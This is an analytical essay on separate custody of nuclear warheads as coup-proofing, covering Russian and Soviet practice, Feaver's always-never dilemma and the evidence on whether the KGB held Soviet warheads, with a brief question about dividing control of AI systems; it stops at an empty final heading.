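# Separate custody of nuclear warheads as protection against coups, and whether autocrats could hold powerful AI the same way

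## Coups, coup-proofing and the separate powers over a nuclear weapon

Under separate custody, one organisation stores and guards a country's nuclear warheads while another operates the missiles, aircraft or ships that would carry them. Russia keeps its shorter-range nuclear weapons this way. Governments do this partly because a warhead in a locked store is harder to steal, set off by accident or fire without orders. Another explanation is that separate custody protects the ruler from his own generals, because nobody who commands missiles also holds warheads. Whether this explanation is right depends on what plotters need to carry out a coup and how a nuclear weapon could help them.

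### The ruler's problem

A military strong enough to defeat rebels is also strong enough to overthrow the leader it serves, but a leader who weakens it to prevent a coup becomes more vulnerable to rebellion. Political scientists call this trade-off the guardianship dilemma, and Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War*, treats it as the long-standing theme of research on soldiers and rulers. The trade-off may be less rigid than it sounds. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, point out that a serious outside threat can make officers more loyal, because officers who overthrow a government inherit its enemies. Soldiers can also betray a ruler without a coup, by standing aside when a crowd or a rebel army arrives. Paine (2022) argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact.

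A coup is an attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers, to remove the ruler illegally, whereas rebels in a civil war come from outside the state. The strategist Edward Luttwak, in his 1969 handbook, described a coup as infiltrating "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus" and using it to take control of the rest from the government. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, builds on that description and stresses that a small group seizes power quickly and that the remaining officials and the population soon accept it. He counts fifty-five attempted coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful.

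Coup-proofing covers the measures a ruler takes to make a coup less likely, or less likely to succeed. (Sudduth uses the word more narrowly, for measures that reduce the army's ability to organise one. Higher pay and better equipment also buy goodwill, but they leave the army stronger if the goodwill runs out.) The tools are fairly standard:

- Parallel forces give the ruler troops of his own outside the regular army.
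- Loyal appointments put relatives, or members of his tribe or sect, in the posts a plotter would need.
- Rotation moves commanders on before they can build a following among their men.
- Informers and overlapping security agencies watch the officers and one another, each with its own line to the ruler.
- Divided command splits the forces into bodies that seldom train together or talk, which makes joint action hard.

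Purges remove the officers whom none of this has reassured the ruler about.

Counterbalancing, the first of these tools, is coup-proofing by setting up armed bodies outside the regular army that can resist it. Ülgül and Demir give border guards, secret police and bodyguard units as examples, each under a chain of command parallel to the army's. Quinlivan writes that such a force must be loyal, and big enough and near enough to fight disloyal troops around the few places that matter. It also needs equipment like the army's and a line to the ruler that bypasses the defence ministry, but it does not have to be able to win a civil war. In the 1970s Saudi Arabia decided to station its regular army at the edges of the country and put National Guard garrisons between the army and the capital.

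Quinlivan also mentions a Saudi practice that is closer to separate custody than any palace guard is. The air force commonly restricts fuel for training flights, which limits how far the aircraft can go. The pilots have working aircraft, but somebody else controls the fuel they would need to misuse them.

Armies handled like this tend to fight badly, and the ruler still has foreign enemies. Sudduth describes work by Cameron Brown and colleagues that used global data from 1970 to 2001 and found that leaders make up for this weakness with alliances and weapons of mass destruction. So the rulers most afraid of their officers have an extra reason to want nuclear weapons, which someone in the military will eventually have to handle.

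### From the store to the launch

Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, is a good example of how many hands a warhead passes through. Podvig and Serrat (2017), in *Lock them Up*, reconstructed the Russian system from open sources, so some steps in their account are inferred. Suppose the warhead is for a short-range ballistic missile.

In peacetime the warhead is probably kept in one of twelve national-level stores, in this case Vologda-20, more than 1,000 km from the missile unit. The 12th Main Directorate, a body within the Russian defence ministry, stores, guards and maintains it. In what Russian planners call a "threatening period", the directorate moves it to a smaller store in the Kaliningrad region, one of 34 such base-level sites. If a further order comes, the directorate's troops load the warhead, still in its container, onto a special truck. They seem normally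 to drive it to a meeting point away from the missile base, where the launch crews bring the missiles. The directorate's people also attach the warhead to its missile there, a step called mating. The missile unit takes over the warhead only when the armed missile goes on combat duty.

Until then the directorate has custody, which means physical possession of the weapon, including its storage, guarding, upkeep and transport. The missile unit is the delivery force, which operates the missiles, aircraft or ships that carry the weapon.

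Two steps remain before firing. If the weapon has a use-control lock, a crew with the warhead mounted on its missile still cannot use it until somebody enters a code. Arceneaux, in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, divides the controls on a weapon into administrative, physical and technical ones, and observes that technical controls let leaders leave a weapon with soldiers without giving the soldiers control over its use. Whoever keeps the codes therefore has a power separate from custody and from delivery.

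Use authority is the right to order that the weapon be used, which is different from the ability to use it. In Russia the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a *Cheget*, a briefcase for communicating with the nuclear forces. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) reports disagreement about whether a launch takes all three men or any one of them, with most informed sources favouring any one. Britain shows the difference between right and ability more clearly, because its submarine commanders could still, in 2013, fire their missiles without any input from outside, according to the same volume. Such a commander has custody, the means of delivery and the practical ability to launch, and lacks only permission.

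Custody, delivery, codes and use authority can thus be held by four bodies or, nearly, by one. Russia separates custody from delivery for some weapons and combines them for others. Its land-based intercontinental missiles and its submarine missiles stand on duty with the warheads already on them, so the delivery force has custody, even though the 12th Main Directorate's crews fit the warheads and come back to service the land-based ones. Custody is separate for the bombers and the shorter-range systems. The missiles that matter most are therefore exceptions to the view of Russia as a state that never lets its rocket forces hold warheads. Until 2009, most of the custodial units at operational bases belonged to the service they supplied, such as the air force or the rocket forces.

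### The argument for separation

As a form of coup-proofing, the case for separate custody runs roughly as follows.

1. A plotter gains from having something to threaten people with, and no threat is bigger than a usable nuclear weapon.
2. A usable weapon takes a warhead and something to carry it, plus a code if the weapon has a lock.
3. If one body holds the warheads and another the missiles, and the two answer to the ruler by different routes, then nobody below the ruler commands a usable weapon.
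4. A general with missiles and no warheads cannot threaten the capital or a foreign power with nuclear attack. A custodian with warheads and no missiles has little use for them.
5. Either one must therefore recruit the other, and each person he approaches may report him. Some plots leak, and others never start.

The last step is ordinary coup-proofing logic. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) similarly describe counterbalancing as a way of making it harder for plotters to coordinate.

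The argument rests mostly on step 3, and whether that step holds depends on who the plotter is. Albrecht and Eibl distinguish elite officers from lower-ranking combat officers because the two have different opportunities and capacities for a coup. Separate custody constrains a combat officer, such as the commander of a missile brigade, rather well, but it does much less against a defence minister. In Russia the 12th Main Directorate belongs to the defence ministry, so the chains of command for warheads and missiles meet at the minister, one level below the president. A minister who turned on the president could therefore give apparently valid orders to the people who hold each.

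Step 4 oversimplifies slightly. Many of the missiles and aircraft also carry conventional weapons, so a general without warheads can still bombard the presidential palace. The custodian has trucks and guards, and a stolen warhead would frighten people even without a missile or aircraft to deliver it. Separation keeps either of them from quickly making a credible nuclear threat at a distance without the other's help.

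Separate custody also protects a ruler only while the warheads are in storage. Once crews mount them on missiles, as a ruler would order during a crisis with a foreign enemy, the delivery force has the whole weapon except for any codes.

A warhead custodian is not normally a counterbalancing force either. By Quinlivan's test, a parallel military must be able to fight near the centre of power, and troops guarding bunkers hundreds of kilometres away cannot. Separate custody keeps the warheads from plotters without giving the ruler any soldiers to fight a coup.

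### What a bomb could do for a plotter

It is harder to judge how much a nuclear weapon would help coup plotters, because none have ever used one. In 1978 the political scientist Lewis Dunn suggested that people competing for power in coup-prone countries might come to want nuclear weapons for leverage. After Pakistan's bloodless military coup in 1999, a Carnegie Endowment article from that year raised the possibility of future revolts involving nuclear arms. The closest thing to a test came from France.

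On the night of 21 April 1961, French generals who opposed Algerian independence seized Algiers. Technicians were preparing a nuclear test at Reggan, far to the south in the Sahara. According to Yves Rocard, a physicist who helped found the French programme, the rebel leader Maurice Challe telephoned Jean Thiry, the general in charge of the test, and asked him not to set off his "little bomb" but to "keep it for us, it will always be useful". President de Gaulle wanted the test held sooner. Thiry hesitated for about a day, then detonated the device at 6:05 a.m. on 25 April, about four hours after the generals in Algiers had given up.

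Bruno Tertrais, who reconstructs the episode in Sokolski and Tertrais, doubts that the rebels could have used the device as a weapon. The assembly mechanism was in the test tower, about 50 km from the stores, and they would have had to design a new way to set the device off. It was useful to them for blackmail, or just as proof that they had it. De Gaulle seems to have thought similarly, since the evidence suggests that he hurried the test mainly to show who was in charge. Tertrais concludes that the device was never really in danger. Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, writing in the same volume, are less reassured, because the outcome depended on one general's decision.

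Peter Feaver, a scholar of nuclear command, found that control of nuclear weapons served as a sign of who governed in all four countries that Sokolski and Tertrais's contributors studied (France, the Soviet Union, China and Pakistan). When President Boris Yeltsin had a heart attack in 1995, his chief of security, Alexander Korzhakov, took away his nuclear briefcase, the *Cheget*, and reportedly said, "Whoever has the button has the power." A coup succeeds when undecided officials conclude that it has already succeeded, and visible control of the arsenal might help persuade them.

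A plotter might also use the weapons to deter foreign intervention. A neighbour or ally willing to send troops to rescue the ruler would be more hesitant to do so if the plotters had a working warhead. This argument is not based on an actual case, and it requires the plotters to have a complete weapon or at least appear to have one.

During the June 2023 mutiny of Wagner, a Russian mercenary company, a column of 75 vehicles left the main advance on Moscow and came within about 110 km of Voronezh-45, a warhead store run by the 12th Main Directorate, according to The Moscow Times' *Wagner Neared Russian Nuclear Base During Rebellion* (2023), which drew on tracking by the news agency Reuters. Ukraine's head of military intelligence, Kyrylo Budanov, asserted in *Wagner fighters neared Russian nuclear base during revolt* that the fighters had reached the base and wanted small nuclear devices to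 "raise the stakes", and that only the closed doors of the store had stopped them. He offered no evidence, and Reuters could not establish whether the fighters had reached the base.

Plotters cannot use a warhead to occupy a ministry. They need men at the broadcasting station and tanks on the bridges, and they can hardly threaten to destroy the city they hope to govern while their own troops are in it. The rebels in Algiers had six regiments they could count on and needed them in the coastal cities. Seizing Reggan would have meant flying perhaps 1,000 to 1,500 men about 1,000 miles south, and there is no sign that they planned it. In Damascus in 1984, when President Hafez al-Asad suspected his brother Rifaat of trying to succeed him, Rifaat's four brigades faced loyal units that Hafez brought into the capital. The standoff lasted more than a month and ended in a conversation between the brothers.

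Separate custody therefore guards against a fairly narrow danger, that plotters who already have troops will use warheads to bargain, to look like a government or to hold off a rescue. A ruler might reasonably want that protection. But he would want his warheads locked up even if he trusted every officer, so a separate store is poor evidence that he feared a coup.

The parts of a powerful AI system can also be held separately: the model weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model), the compute (the chips and data centers that run it), and operating authority (the right to decide what the model does, for whom and with what access). Could an autocrat protect himself from a coup by dividing them among rival agencies? Would a plotter who held only one be unable to use the system, just as a general with missiles but no warheads cannot launch a nuclear attack?

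## The always-never dilemma when the ruler fears his own officers

Locking warheads away from their missiles makes them harder to misuse but slower to use. Governments want nuclear weapons to always work when a leader validly orders their use and never work otherwise, but most measures that help with one goal hurt the other. Peter Feaver called this the always-never dilemma.

The "always" side can fail if an enemy destroys the weapons, or kills the leaders and cuts their communications so that no order goes out, which strategists call decapitation. The "never" side can fail through an accident, such as a crew mishandling a badly designed weapon. It can also fail if an officer fires without permission, which he may do in defiance of his superiors or to avoid losing the weapon to enemy troops about to overrun his position. The political scientist Arceneaux illustrates the trade-off with a government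 that fears a surprise attack and so keeps its weapons fully assembled, which makes it easier for a crew to fire one without permission. A government that fears such a crew keeps the weapons in pieces, and then needs longer to answer an attack.

Feaver called control assertive when leaders keep the power to use the weapons for themselves, and delegative when they pass it down to commanders. The distinction depends on who is able to fire in practice, so Britain's control of its submarine missiles is delegative even though only the prime minister may order their use.

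### Which states choose which

In 1992, when outsiders knew very little about how newer nuclear states ran their arsenals, Feaver predicted that stable relations between civilians and soldiers lead to delegative control and volatile relations to assertive control. He also predicted that control becomes more delegative as "time-urgency", the need to have weapons ready for immediate use, rises. Time-urgency is high if, for example, war seems likely or an enemy could quickly destroy the arsenal or its communications. *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Arceneaux 2015) tests both predictions.

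The prediction about soldiers is based on the idea that a leader, like an employer, cannot watch his staff all the time. If he trusts his officers, he gives them the weapons, which are then more likely to survive an attack and still be usable. If he thinks the officers might use the weapons against him, he keeps custody himself.

This prediction fails in India and Pakistan, which look like easy tests of it. Indian officers have not attempted a coup since independence in 1947, so Indian leaders should have been willing to give the armed forces the bomb. Instead, at least until the mid-2000s, the atomic energy department held the fissile cores, the defence research organisation held the triggers and detonators, and the armed forces had only the missiles and aircraft. Pakistan's army has taken over the government four times, yet its commanders can get usable weapons early in a crisis. Arceneaux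 argues that time-urgency doesn't explain the difference either, because each country borders a nuclear-armed rival that it has fought, yet their systems are very different.

These failures matter less than they might seem to for a ruler who fears his own officers. Feaver's prediction assumes that a political leader decides how much control to give the soldiers. In Pakistan the army took over the nuclear programme in the 1977 coup, so the decision fell to the officers Feaver expected a leader to fear. India also fits poorly, because Feaver's definition of stable relations requires a military that has "enjoyed a fairly high degree of autonomy" and still stayed out of politics. India's military has stayed out of politics without having much autonomy. Civilian leaders abolished the post of commander-in-chief soon after independence, and until 2019 they refused to put one officer over all three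 services. India has never had a coup, but Arun Prakash, a retired Indian admiral, gave Arceneaux an account that matches Feaver's mechanism. He said civilians kept nuclear weapons from the military largely because they feared giving it leverage over them.

A bigger weakness is that the two predictions conflict when a ruler has both a coup-prone army and a dangerous neighbour. In *Beyond the Rubicon*, Arceneaux (2019) tries to settle which one holds. Soldiers launch the missiles and fly the aircraft, so any leader who means to use a nuclear weapon must eventually hand it over to them. Arceneaux therefore sorts countries by when leaders do so. Under delegative control, commanders can use the weapons even in peacetime. Under assertive control, they get that ability only late in a crisis. Under conditional control, an intermediate type that he adds, leaders hold the weapons centrally in peacetime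 and release them early in a crisis.

To predict which type a country adopts, he asks whether a neighbour has much stronger conventional forces and could easily invade, and then whether threats at home endanger the regime. If neither is true, the type depends on how much freedom the armed forces have to run their own affairs.

| Much stronger enemy nearby | Regime under threat at home | Predicted control | Cases |
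|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Delegative | France until 1991 |
| Yes | Yes | Conditional | Pakistan, North Korea |
| No | Yes | Assertive | South Africa under apartheid |
| No | No | Delegative if the military has high autonomy | Britain, France since 1991, Israel |
| No | No | Assertive if the military has low autonomy | India, China |

By his count, the theory correctly predicts seven of eight cases. The exception is Israel, where civilians seem to keep custody. He excludes North Korea for lack of evidence. This record is weaker evidence about causes than about outcomes. He codes China as free of serious threats to the regime, even during the Cultural Revolution, and attributes its assertive control to the military's low autonomy. Yet he also reports that Mao Zedong worried about domestic rivals getting control of the weapons. The theory would have predicted assertive control even if he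 had coded China as threatened, so we can't tell from this case which cause was at work.

South Africa is his only example of a threatened regime with no dangerous neighbour, but its leaders did not fear their officers. President P. W. Botha depended on the armed forces to keep white minority rule in place, yet he refused their requests for a more offensive nuclear force. "Threats at home" in this theory covers revolts and mass protests as well as coups. None of the cases cleanly shows an autocrat who centralised control only because he feared his generals.

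### What a plot adds to an accident

A government worried about accidents and deranged officers is guarding against rare events that usually involve one weapon or one person. Requiring two people to act is a good remedy, because both are unlikely to become deranged at the same time. Britain's defence ministry has used the same reasoning to argue that its submarines do not need coded locks, since many members of the crew would have to act together to launch.

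A competent plotter can get round a two-man rule by recruiting the second man. He waits until a friend is on duty and finds out which orders a crew will accept as genuine. He can also wait for a foreign crisis, when the warheads are out of storage. Good training and strong loyalty within a unit make accidents less likely, but they also make the unit better at carrying out a plot. An autocrat who expects deliberate seizure therefore wants more barriers than preventing accidents alone would justify, and wants them between organisations as well as individuals.

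These controls delay the use of the weapons and make the ruler a more valuable target. If nobody else can release the weapons, an enemy who kills him or cuts him off may have disarmed the country. Arceneaux says such systems "fail safe", because the weapons probably go unused when command breaks down. That reassures everyone else, but it makes the weapons less dependable for the government that was counting on them.

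According to Blair's *Mad Fiction* (2014), Soviet leaders rejected predelegation, or advance permission for subordinates to use weapons under stated conditions, because it was alien to a political culture of control from the top. Fearing decapitation, they then dug deep command bunkers and built a "dead hand" system to automate retaliation. (North Korea has since written a form of automatic retaliation into law.) The Soviets also copied the American policy of launching on warning, before the enemy's missiles land, which means trusting satellites and radars that sometimes raise false alarms. They reduced the risk from their own officers but accepted a greater risk of launching by mistake.

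Blair describes how a series of American presidents gave generals and admirals advance authority to launch nuclear weapons under certain conditions. John F. Kennedy's advisers thought the arrangements he inherited from Dwight Eisenhower could easily lead to an unauthorised launch. Kennedy neither renewed nor revoked them, because he worried that overruling Eisenhower, a revered general, would hurt his standing at the Pentagon. Thomas Power, who commanded the strategic forces during the Cuban missile crisis, was certain that he could order a launch if he lost contact with the president. Kennedy could tolerate that ambiguity partly because he did not expect Power to overthrow him.

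### Two custodians in numbers

Suppose two bodies must both act before a weapon can be fired, as when one holds the warheads and the other the missiles. For illustration, assume each has a 2% chance of failing to carry out a valid order from the ruler and a 10% chance of joining a plot if someone starts one. If a single body controlled everything, valid orders would fail 2% of the time and plotters would get a usable weapon 10% of the time.

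If the two bodies decide independently, the plotters' chance of winning over both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The ruler also needs both, so his order gets through with probability 0.98 × 0.98 and fails about 4% of the time. The second body cuts the risk of seizure by nine percentage points and raises the risk that his order fails by about two.

That trade is worthwhile if he thinks his officers are that likely to join. If the chance is instead 0.1%, which may be closer to what a British prime minister would assume, the second body removes only about a tenth of a percentage point of risk and still lowers reliability by two points. This is roughly why Feaver expected leaders who fear coups to lean towards "never".

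The result depends heavily on independence. Let *p* be the chance that each body joins and *r* the correlation between their decisions, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that they always do the same thing. The chance that both join is

*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. It is as if the two bodies acted as a single body half the time and decided separately the other half. Once the plotters have recruited one body, their chance of recruiting the other is 55%, compared with 10% if the two were independent.

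Adding custodians does not help much. Under the same assumptions, requiring a third body to act lowers the chance of seizure only from 5.5% to 5.05%, and adding more bodies cannot bring it below 5%, because half the time they all act together. With three bodies, a valid order also fails almost 6% of the time, if their failures are independent.

Separation therefore protects a ruler only while the custodians do not conspire. Officers who trained at the same academy, fear the same purge or have just lost the same war may well reach the same conclusion about their ruler. A plotter who commands both bodies can order them to cooperate. In the Soviet coup of August 1991, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the main security service, were both plotters. Collusion can also become more likely during a coup, as officers who would have stayed loyal start to think that the plotters are winning.

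A ruler can try to lower *r*. According to Arceneaux, India's armed forces may not coordinate with civilian agencies on nuclear matters without approval from the prime minister's office. This makes it harder for the people with missiles and the people with warheads to reach a quiet agreement. The army, navy and air force also take turns running the nuclear command, so no one service dominates it. Autocrats often go further and encourage rivalry between agencies. If two custodians disliked each other enough, *r* would be negative and the chance of seizure would fall below 1%. But the chance that a valid order fails would probably rise, because custodians who will not talk to each other may be slow to carry it out together.

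### Autocrats who hand the weapons over

However, several autocracies have not chosen assertive control. In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) classifies China's control as assertive but Russia's and North Korea's as conditional. Pakistan had conditional control under General Pervez Musharraf, who had taken power in a coup. Saddam Hussein, who worried constantly about plots, gave Iraqi missile forces advance permission in 1991 to use chemical and biological warheads in certain circumstances.

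Arceneaux writes that Russia keeps warheads off its ballistic missiles in peacetime, except for its intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. For those, Moscow has to depend on codes and launch procedures.

Iraq, Pakistan and North Korea each faced an enemy with much stronger conventional forces. A ruler in that position may fear his officers and still decide that a weapon they cannot fire in time is not worth having.

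## Did the KGB hold the Soviet Union's nuclear warheads?

The Soviet Union is the standard example of an autocracy that kept nuclear warheads away from its soldiers. In the usual account, the KGB held the warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft until the late 1960s, when it passed them to the armed forces. The KGB answered to the Communist Party's leaders, not the defence minister, so its custody would have kept a disloyal minister from commanding both the warheads and the missiles.

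Little evidence supports this account. KGB troops may have guarded warhead depots around 1960, and KGB officers watched the soldiers who worked with the weapons. But most of the evidence suggests that the atomic industry held the warheads until 1958 and the defence ministry held them after that.

### Where the claim comes from

*Special Departments in the Armed Forces* says that the KGB had custody of nuclear charges and transported them until the late 1960s, when it "apparently relinquished its physical control". The text is part of a 1989 American government study of the Soviet Union that the Federation of American Scientists later put online. It cites only "Western sources" for the claim.

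An earlier Western source, the American journalist John Barron's 1974 book *KGB*, connects KGB custody with the fear of a struggle for power. Barron wrote that the KGB kept the warheads until the military persuaded the leadership that "it would be impractical to use atomic weapons in a future internal struggle". *Russian Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Rates and Storage Site Capacity* (Handler 1999) quotes the sentence in a footnote.

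Barron's sentence names no informant, and it fits two readings. The leaders may have feared that generals would use warheads against them, or they may have wanted the KGB to have warheads it could use on their behalf.

Scholars also cite a 1987 chapter by the political scientist Stephen Meyer on Soviet nuclear operations. Handler relies on it to show that the Soviet air force stored its nuclear weapons apart from its aircraft and to explain how missiles later came to carry their warheads routinely, but he quotes only Barron on KGB custody.

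The closest thing to inside testimony comes from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet army colonel who spied for the United States and Britain in the early 1960s. The CIA's *Soviet Nuclear Weapons*, a field report with information up to mid-1961, does not name its source, but it carries the codeword CHICKADEE, which the agency used for Penkovsky's debriefings, and it matches what Handler attributes to him.

In the report, the KGB guarded the depots, controlled their security, and took warheads by special railway wagon to the units that would use them. The army's Chief Artillery Directorate, under a Colonel General Zhdanov, was responsible for storing, maintaining and supplying the warheads. The report assigns transport to both bodies without explaining how they shared it. A warhead could leave storage only on the authority of the party's Central Committee, passed through the defence minister to the missile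 commander. In Penkovsky's account, then, the KGB guarded the warheads but the army had custody of them.

Penkovsky's information had large gaps, and the CIA marked the report as unevaluated. He could place only one warhead assembly point, near the town of Klintsy, and knew little about the atomic industry's ministry except that it was involved. The report also doesn't mention the 12th Main Directorate, which by Russian accounts had run the central stores since 1958. He may have been describing only the army's shorter-range missiles, which were closest to the artillery's work.

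The later claims may have grown partly out of Penkovsky's, with guarding turning into custody as writers repeated it. *The Penkovskiy Papers*, a book based on his material, came out in 1965, nine years before Barron's. Nothing proves that Barron took the idea from it, but these accounts may not be independent, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

### Four different jobs

The claim of KGB custody runs together four jobs that need not belong to one organisation:

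- A custodian stores, services and moves the warheads.
- Guards keep intruders out of the depot and stop anyone from carrying a warhead away.
- Escorts travel with a warhead in transit.
- Security officers watch the people who do all this and look for signs of disloyalty.

Custodians, guards, escorts and informers give a ruler different amounts of protection. A KGB custodian could refuse to hand over warheads to a rebellious general, and KGB guards could at least shoot at the men he sent to fetch them. KGB escorts would matter only once a warhead was being moved. A KGB informer could warn the ruler but could not stop anyone from opening a bunker. The table shows who probably did each job and how good the evidence is.

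| Job | Until 1958 | 1958 to the late 1960s | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | Atomic industry (good evidence) | Defence ministry (good evidence); KGB (second-hand claims) | Defence ministry and armed services (good evidence) |
| Guarding depots | Unclear | KGB (one spy's report) | Soldiers (undated description of one depot) |
| Escorting transports | Unclear | KGB (the same spy's report); defence ministry officers in 1962 (a participant's memoir) | Soldiers (fairly good evidence) |
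| Watching personnel | Security police (good evidence for the armed forces in general) | KGB (good evidence) | KGB (good evidence) |

### Custody, from the atomic industry to the defence ministry

For most of the first decade after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the armed forces did not keep nuclear weapons. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that the atomic industry stored the weapons, assembled them and delivered them to the troops, much as a civilian commission then held American ones. The industry kept the early weapons as components that only specialised crews could assemble. Releasing a weapon to the military apparently required a joint decision by the political and military leadership.

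*Обеспечение безопасности ядерного оружия* ("Ensuring the security of nuclear weapons"; Verkhovtsev, 2011), an article in a Russian security journal, describes who administered the storage units. They began under the First Main Directorate, the government body that ran the atomic project, and from 1953 came under the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the ministry for the atomic industry. In 1958 the government transferred them to the defence ministry, along with the central storage bases, the warheads inside and the training centres for assembly crews. The article gives the date of this transfer as "by the beginning of 1958" in one passage and August 1958 in another, but on either date the warheads went from one ministry to another without passing through the KGB.

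Lavrenty Beria, formerly Stalin's secret police chief, supervised the atomic project until his arrest in 1953. Someone retelling this loosely could describe it as police custody of the bomb, but the KGB did not exist until 1954.

The 12th Main Directorate traces its history to a special department that the General Staff created on 4 September 1947 to study American nuclear weapons and their effects. Accounts differ on what followed. According to FAS's *12th Main Directorate*, this department merged with the First Main Directorate after the 1949 test to form a military body whose tasks included stockpiling. Handler gives a similar account. In Verkhovtsev's account, the department became the defence ministry's Sixth Directorate, which oversaw the development and testing of weapons, while the storage units stayed with the industry for nine more years.

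Verkhovtsev's version is more detailed, and it agrees with that of Podvig, who cites a 2007 official history of the directorate. Both therefore rely on accounts by the directorate's own people, and such histories leave out embarrassing facts. Verkhovtsev claims that no Soviet or Russian warhead has ever had an accident, but Podvig discusses accidents that could have led to a nuclear detonation. An official historian might also leave out a period when the leadership did not trust the army to guard its own depots.

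According to Handler, the directorate joined the new Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based long-range missiles, in 1959 and returned to the defence ministry's direct control in 1974. If this is right, one service contained both the main warhead custodian and the most powerful delivery force for fifteen years, including much of the period in which the KGB supposedly held the warheads to keep them from the military. Leaders who badly feared a nuclear-armed general would hardly have put the custodian in the rocket forces unless they were relying on an outside check such as KGB guards.

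The move may have changed less than it seems to. Nikolai Beloborodov, the colonel in charge of the Soviet warheads in Cuba in 1962, describes the directorate as a defence ministry body and writes that he took orders directly from its chief. Handler was unsure whether it was called the "12th Main Directorate" before 1974. A document in Saichuk's *Soviet nuclear support troops ("mute" troops) and exercise "Uranium-6"*, an article based on declassified Soviet papers, suggests that it was. Replying to a directive of September 1964, the headquarters of the Kyiv Military District used that name and reported that it did not correspond with the directorate's units or have accurate data on their real names and locations. So the district's generals had no say over depots on their own territory, even though the depots belonged to the defence ministry.

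American intelligence also believed that the defence ministry controlled the depots. According to a 1965 estimate that Handler summarises, the ministry kept the army's weapons in depots that were often far from the units that would use them, and it would probably have to authorise any release. Its storage sites for the air force and the rocket forces were part of the air base or missile complex. The estimate put the number of storage sites at about six by 1955 and about 24 by the end of 1958, with much faster construction after that.

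The analysts wrote the estimate four years after the CIA obtained the report about KGB guards. The two are consistent, since the earlier report also described storage as the army's job. But much of what outsiders knew about the depots came from aerial and satellite photographs, which do not show who employs a bunker's guards. The estimate is therefore stronger evidence for the size of the system than for who staffed it.

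Custody was divided even within the defence ministry. Handler describes 29 national-level stores under the 12th Main Directorate and a much larger number of forward and regional depots run by the armed services. Each service had its own Sixth Directorate to receive warheads from the national stores and oversee their safety, security and accounting. In 1998, according to the American general Eugene Habiger, the 12th Main Directorate took over responsibility for the navy's and the air force's weapons, though most custodial units at their bases stayed with the services until 2009.

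### Guards and escorts

It is harder to judge whether the KGB guarded the depots. For the years around 1960, the case that it did depends on Penkovsky's claim. The claim is plausible because a separate guard force would have given the party some protection while leaving the technical work to specialists.

Saichuk gives the best description of a depot's own staff. Makarov-1, a central depot in the Kyiv Military District, held warheads for the rocket forces, the army, the air defence forces and the air force. It had a separate battalion for its guards and electrified fences, and a guarded perimeter of 17 km. The KGB, the interior ministry and a bank had offices in the closed town of 3,200 people beside the depot. This looks like a military depot with a KGB presence. Saichuk gives no date for the staffing, though, so Penkovsky could still be right about 1961. Soldiers could have replaced KGB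 guards after that.

Beloborodov is a better witness on transport. In *The War was Averted*, he recalls how the 12th Main Directorate took nuclear warheads to Cuba in 1962. Its units prepared the warheads, moved them by rail to the Arctic coast and loaded them on ships. Officers from Moscow travelled with them to Cuba, where military convoys took the warheads to storage sites.

On orders from the top leadership, specialists hid explosives in the hull of the first ship, the *Indigirka*, before it sailed, so that the Soviets could sink it if an enemy tried to capture it. Beloborodov alone kept the key to the room with the firing device. He and the ship's captain were to decide together whether to sink the ship, and Beloborodov would then set off the charges. If the KGB had been the custodian, a KGB officer would probably have had that key.

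The KGB has a small part in Beloborodov's memoir. The trains arrived at a naval base near Murmansk, on territory that the KGB controlled. Two other officers provided counterintelligence cover in Cuba, but he does not say which agency they worked for. The memoir is strong evidence that the directorate had custody in 1962. It casts doubt on Penkovsky's description of KGB transport but doesn't disprove it, because a secret voyage abroad was not a routine delivery, and Beloborodov may not have mentioned KGB guards on the trains.

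### The KGB's officers inside the armed forces

The KGB's clearest role was watching the soldiers. From the 1920s the Soviet security police had "special departments" throughout the armed forces, and these departments later came under the KGB's Third Chief Directorate. Officially they did counterintelligence, but according to the FAS country study they also recruited informers among soldiers, monitored their telephone calls and letters, and decided on security clearances. They could investigate soldiers for disclosing military secrets or losing secret documents. Under Stalin they could also put them on trial, but they had lost that power by 1989.

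Special departments also protected secrets about nuclear weapons. The country study infers that this gave the KGB access to weapons sites and to plans for using the weapons. The KGB had its own strategic communications network, separate from the military's. An officer who wanted to recruit the commander of a warhead depot would have had to worry that one of the depot's staff was an informer whose report could reach Moscow without passing through any general.

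Saichuk describes a 1976 incident that shows how this could fail. Lieutenant General Armenopolov, who commanded an army in Belarus, arrived to inspect a warhead store with people whom the head of the special department had not approved. After finding that most of the loading vehicles had flat tyres, he ordered the base to deliver six nuclear warheads to his missile brigade within four hours. The KGB man objected that the general was abusing his authority and threatened to report him to the counterintelligence leadership.

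Armenopolov then posted his chief of signals at the communications console to stop anyone from contacting the district headquarters or Moscow. No vehicle managed to leave in the next 14 hours, so the readiness test failed badly, and two other officers lost their posts over it. Although Armenopolov was not plotting anything, he had silenced the officer whose job was to report on him, at a warhead store, for most of a day. Either the KGB's separate network did not reach that base or the officer did not use it.

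Other documents from the period of supposed KGB custody also show the KGB watching from outside. Jones (2019), in *Is the Possibility of a Third World War Real?*, found a report of February 1962 in which the Ukrainian KGB told the Ukrainian party leadership about faulty missiles. Two had officially passed their readiness tests, but a source told the KGB that nobody had tested them properly and that, contrary to instructions, they had neither fuel nor warheads. If the KGB had held the country's warheads, it might not have needed an informer to learn that these were missing. This is only a hint, since the missing warheads may have been dummies for the test, and the Ukrainian branch may not have known what the KGB in Moscow knew.

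In a June 1962 memorandum, the KGB complained about poor secrecy at missile sites and during the transport and unloading of "special equipment". Here again it was inspecting other people's work. Its Russian successor, the FSB, has kept a similar role. *The FSB and the U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Partnership* (Bukharin, 2003) describes how the FSB controlled American access to Russian nuclear facilities and staff.

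### Why the late 1960s?

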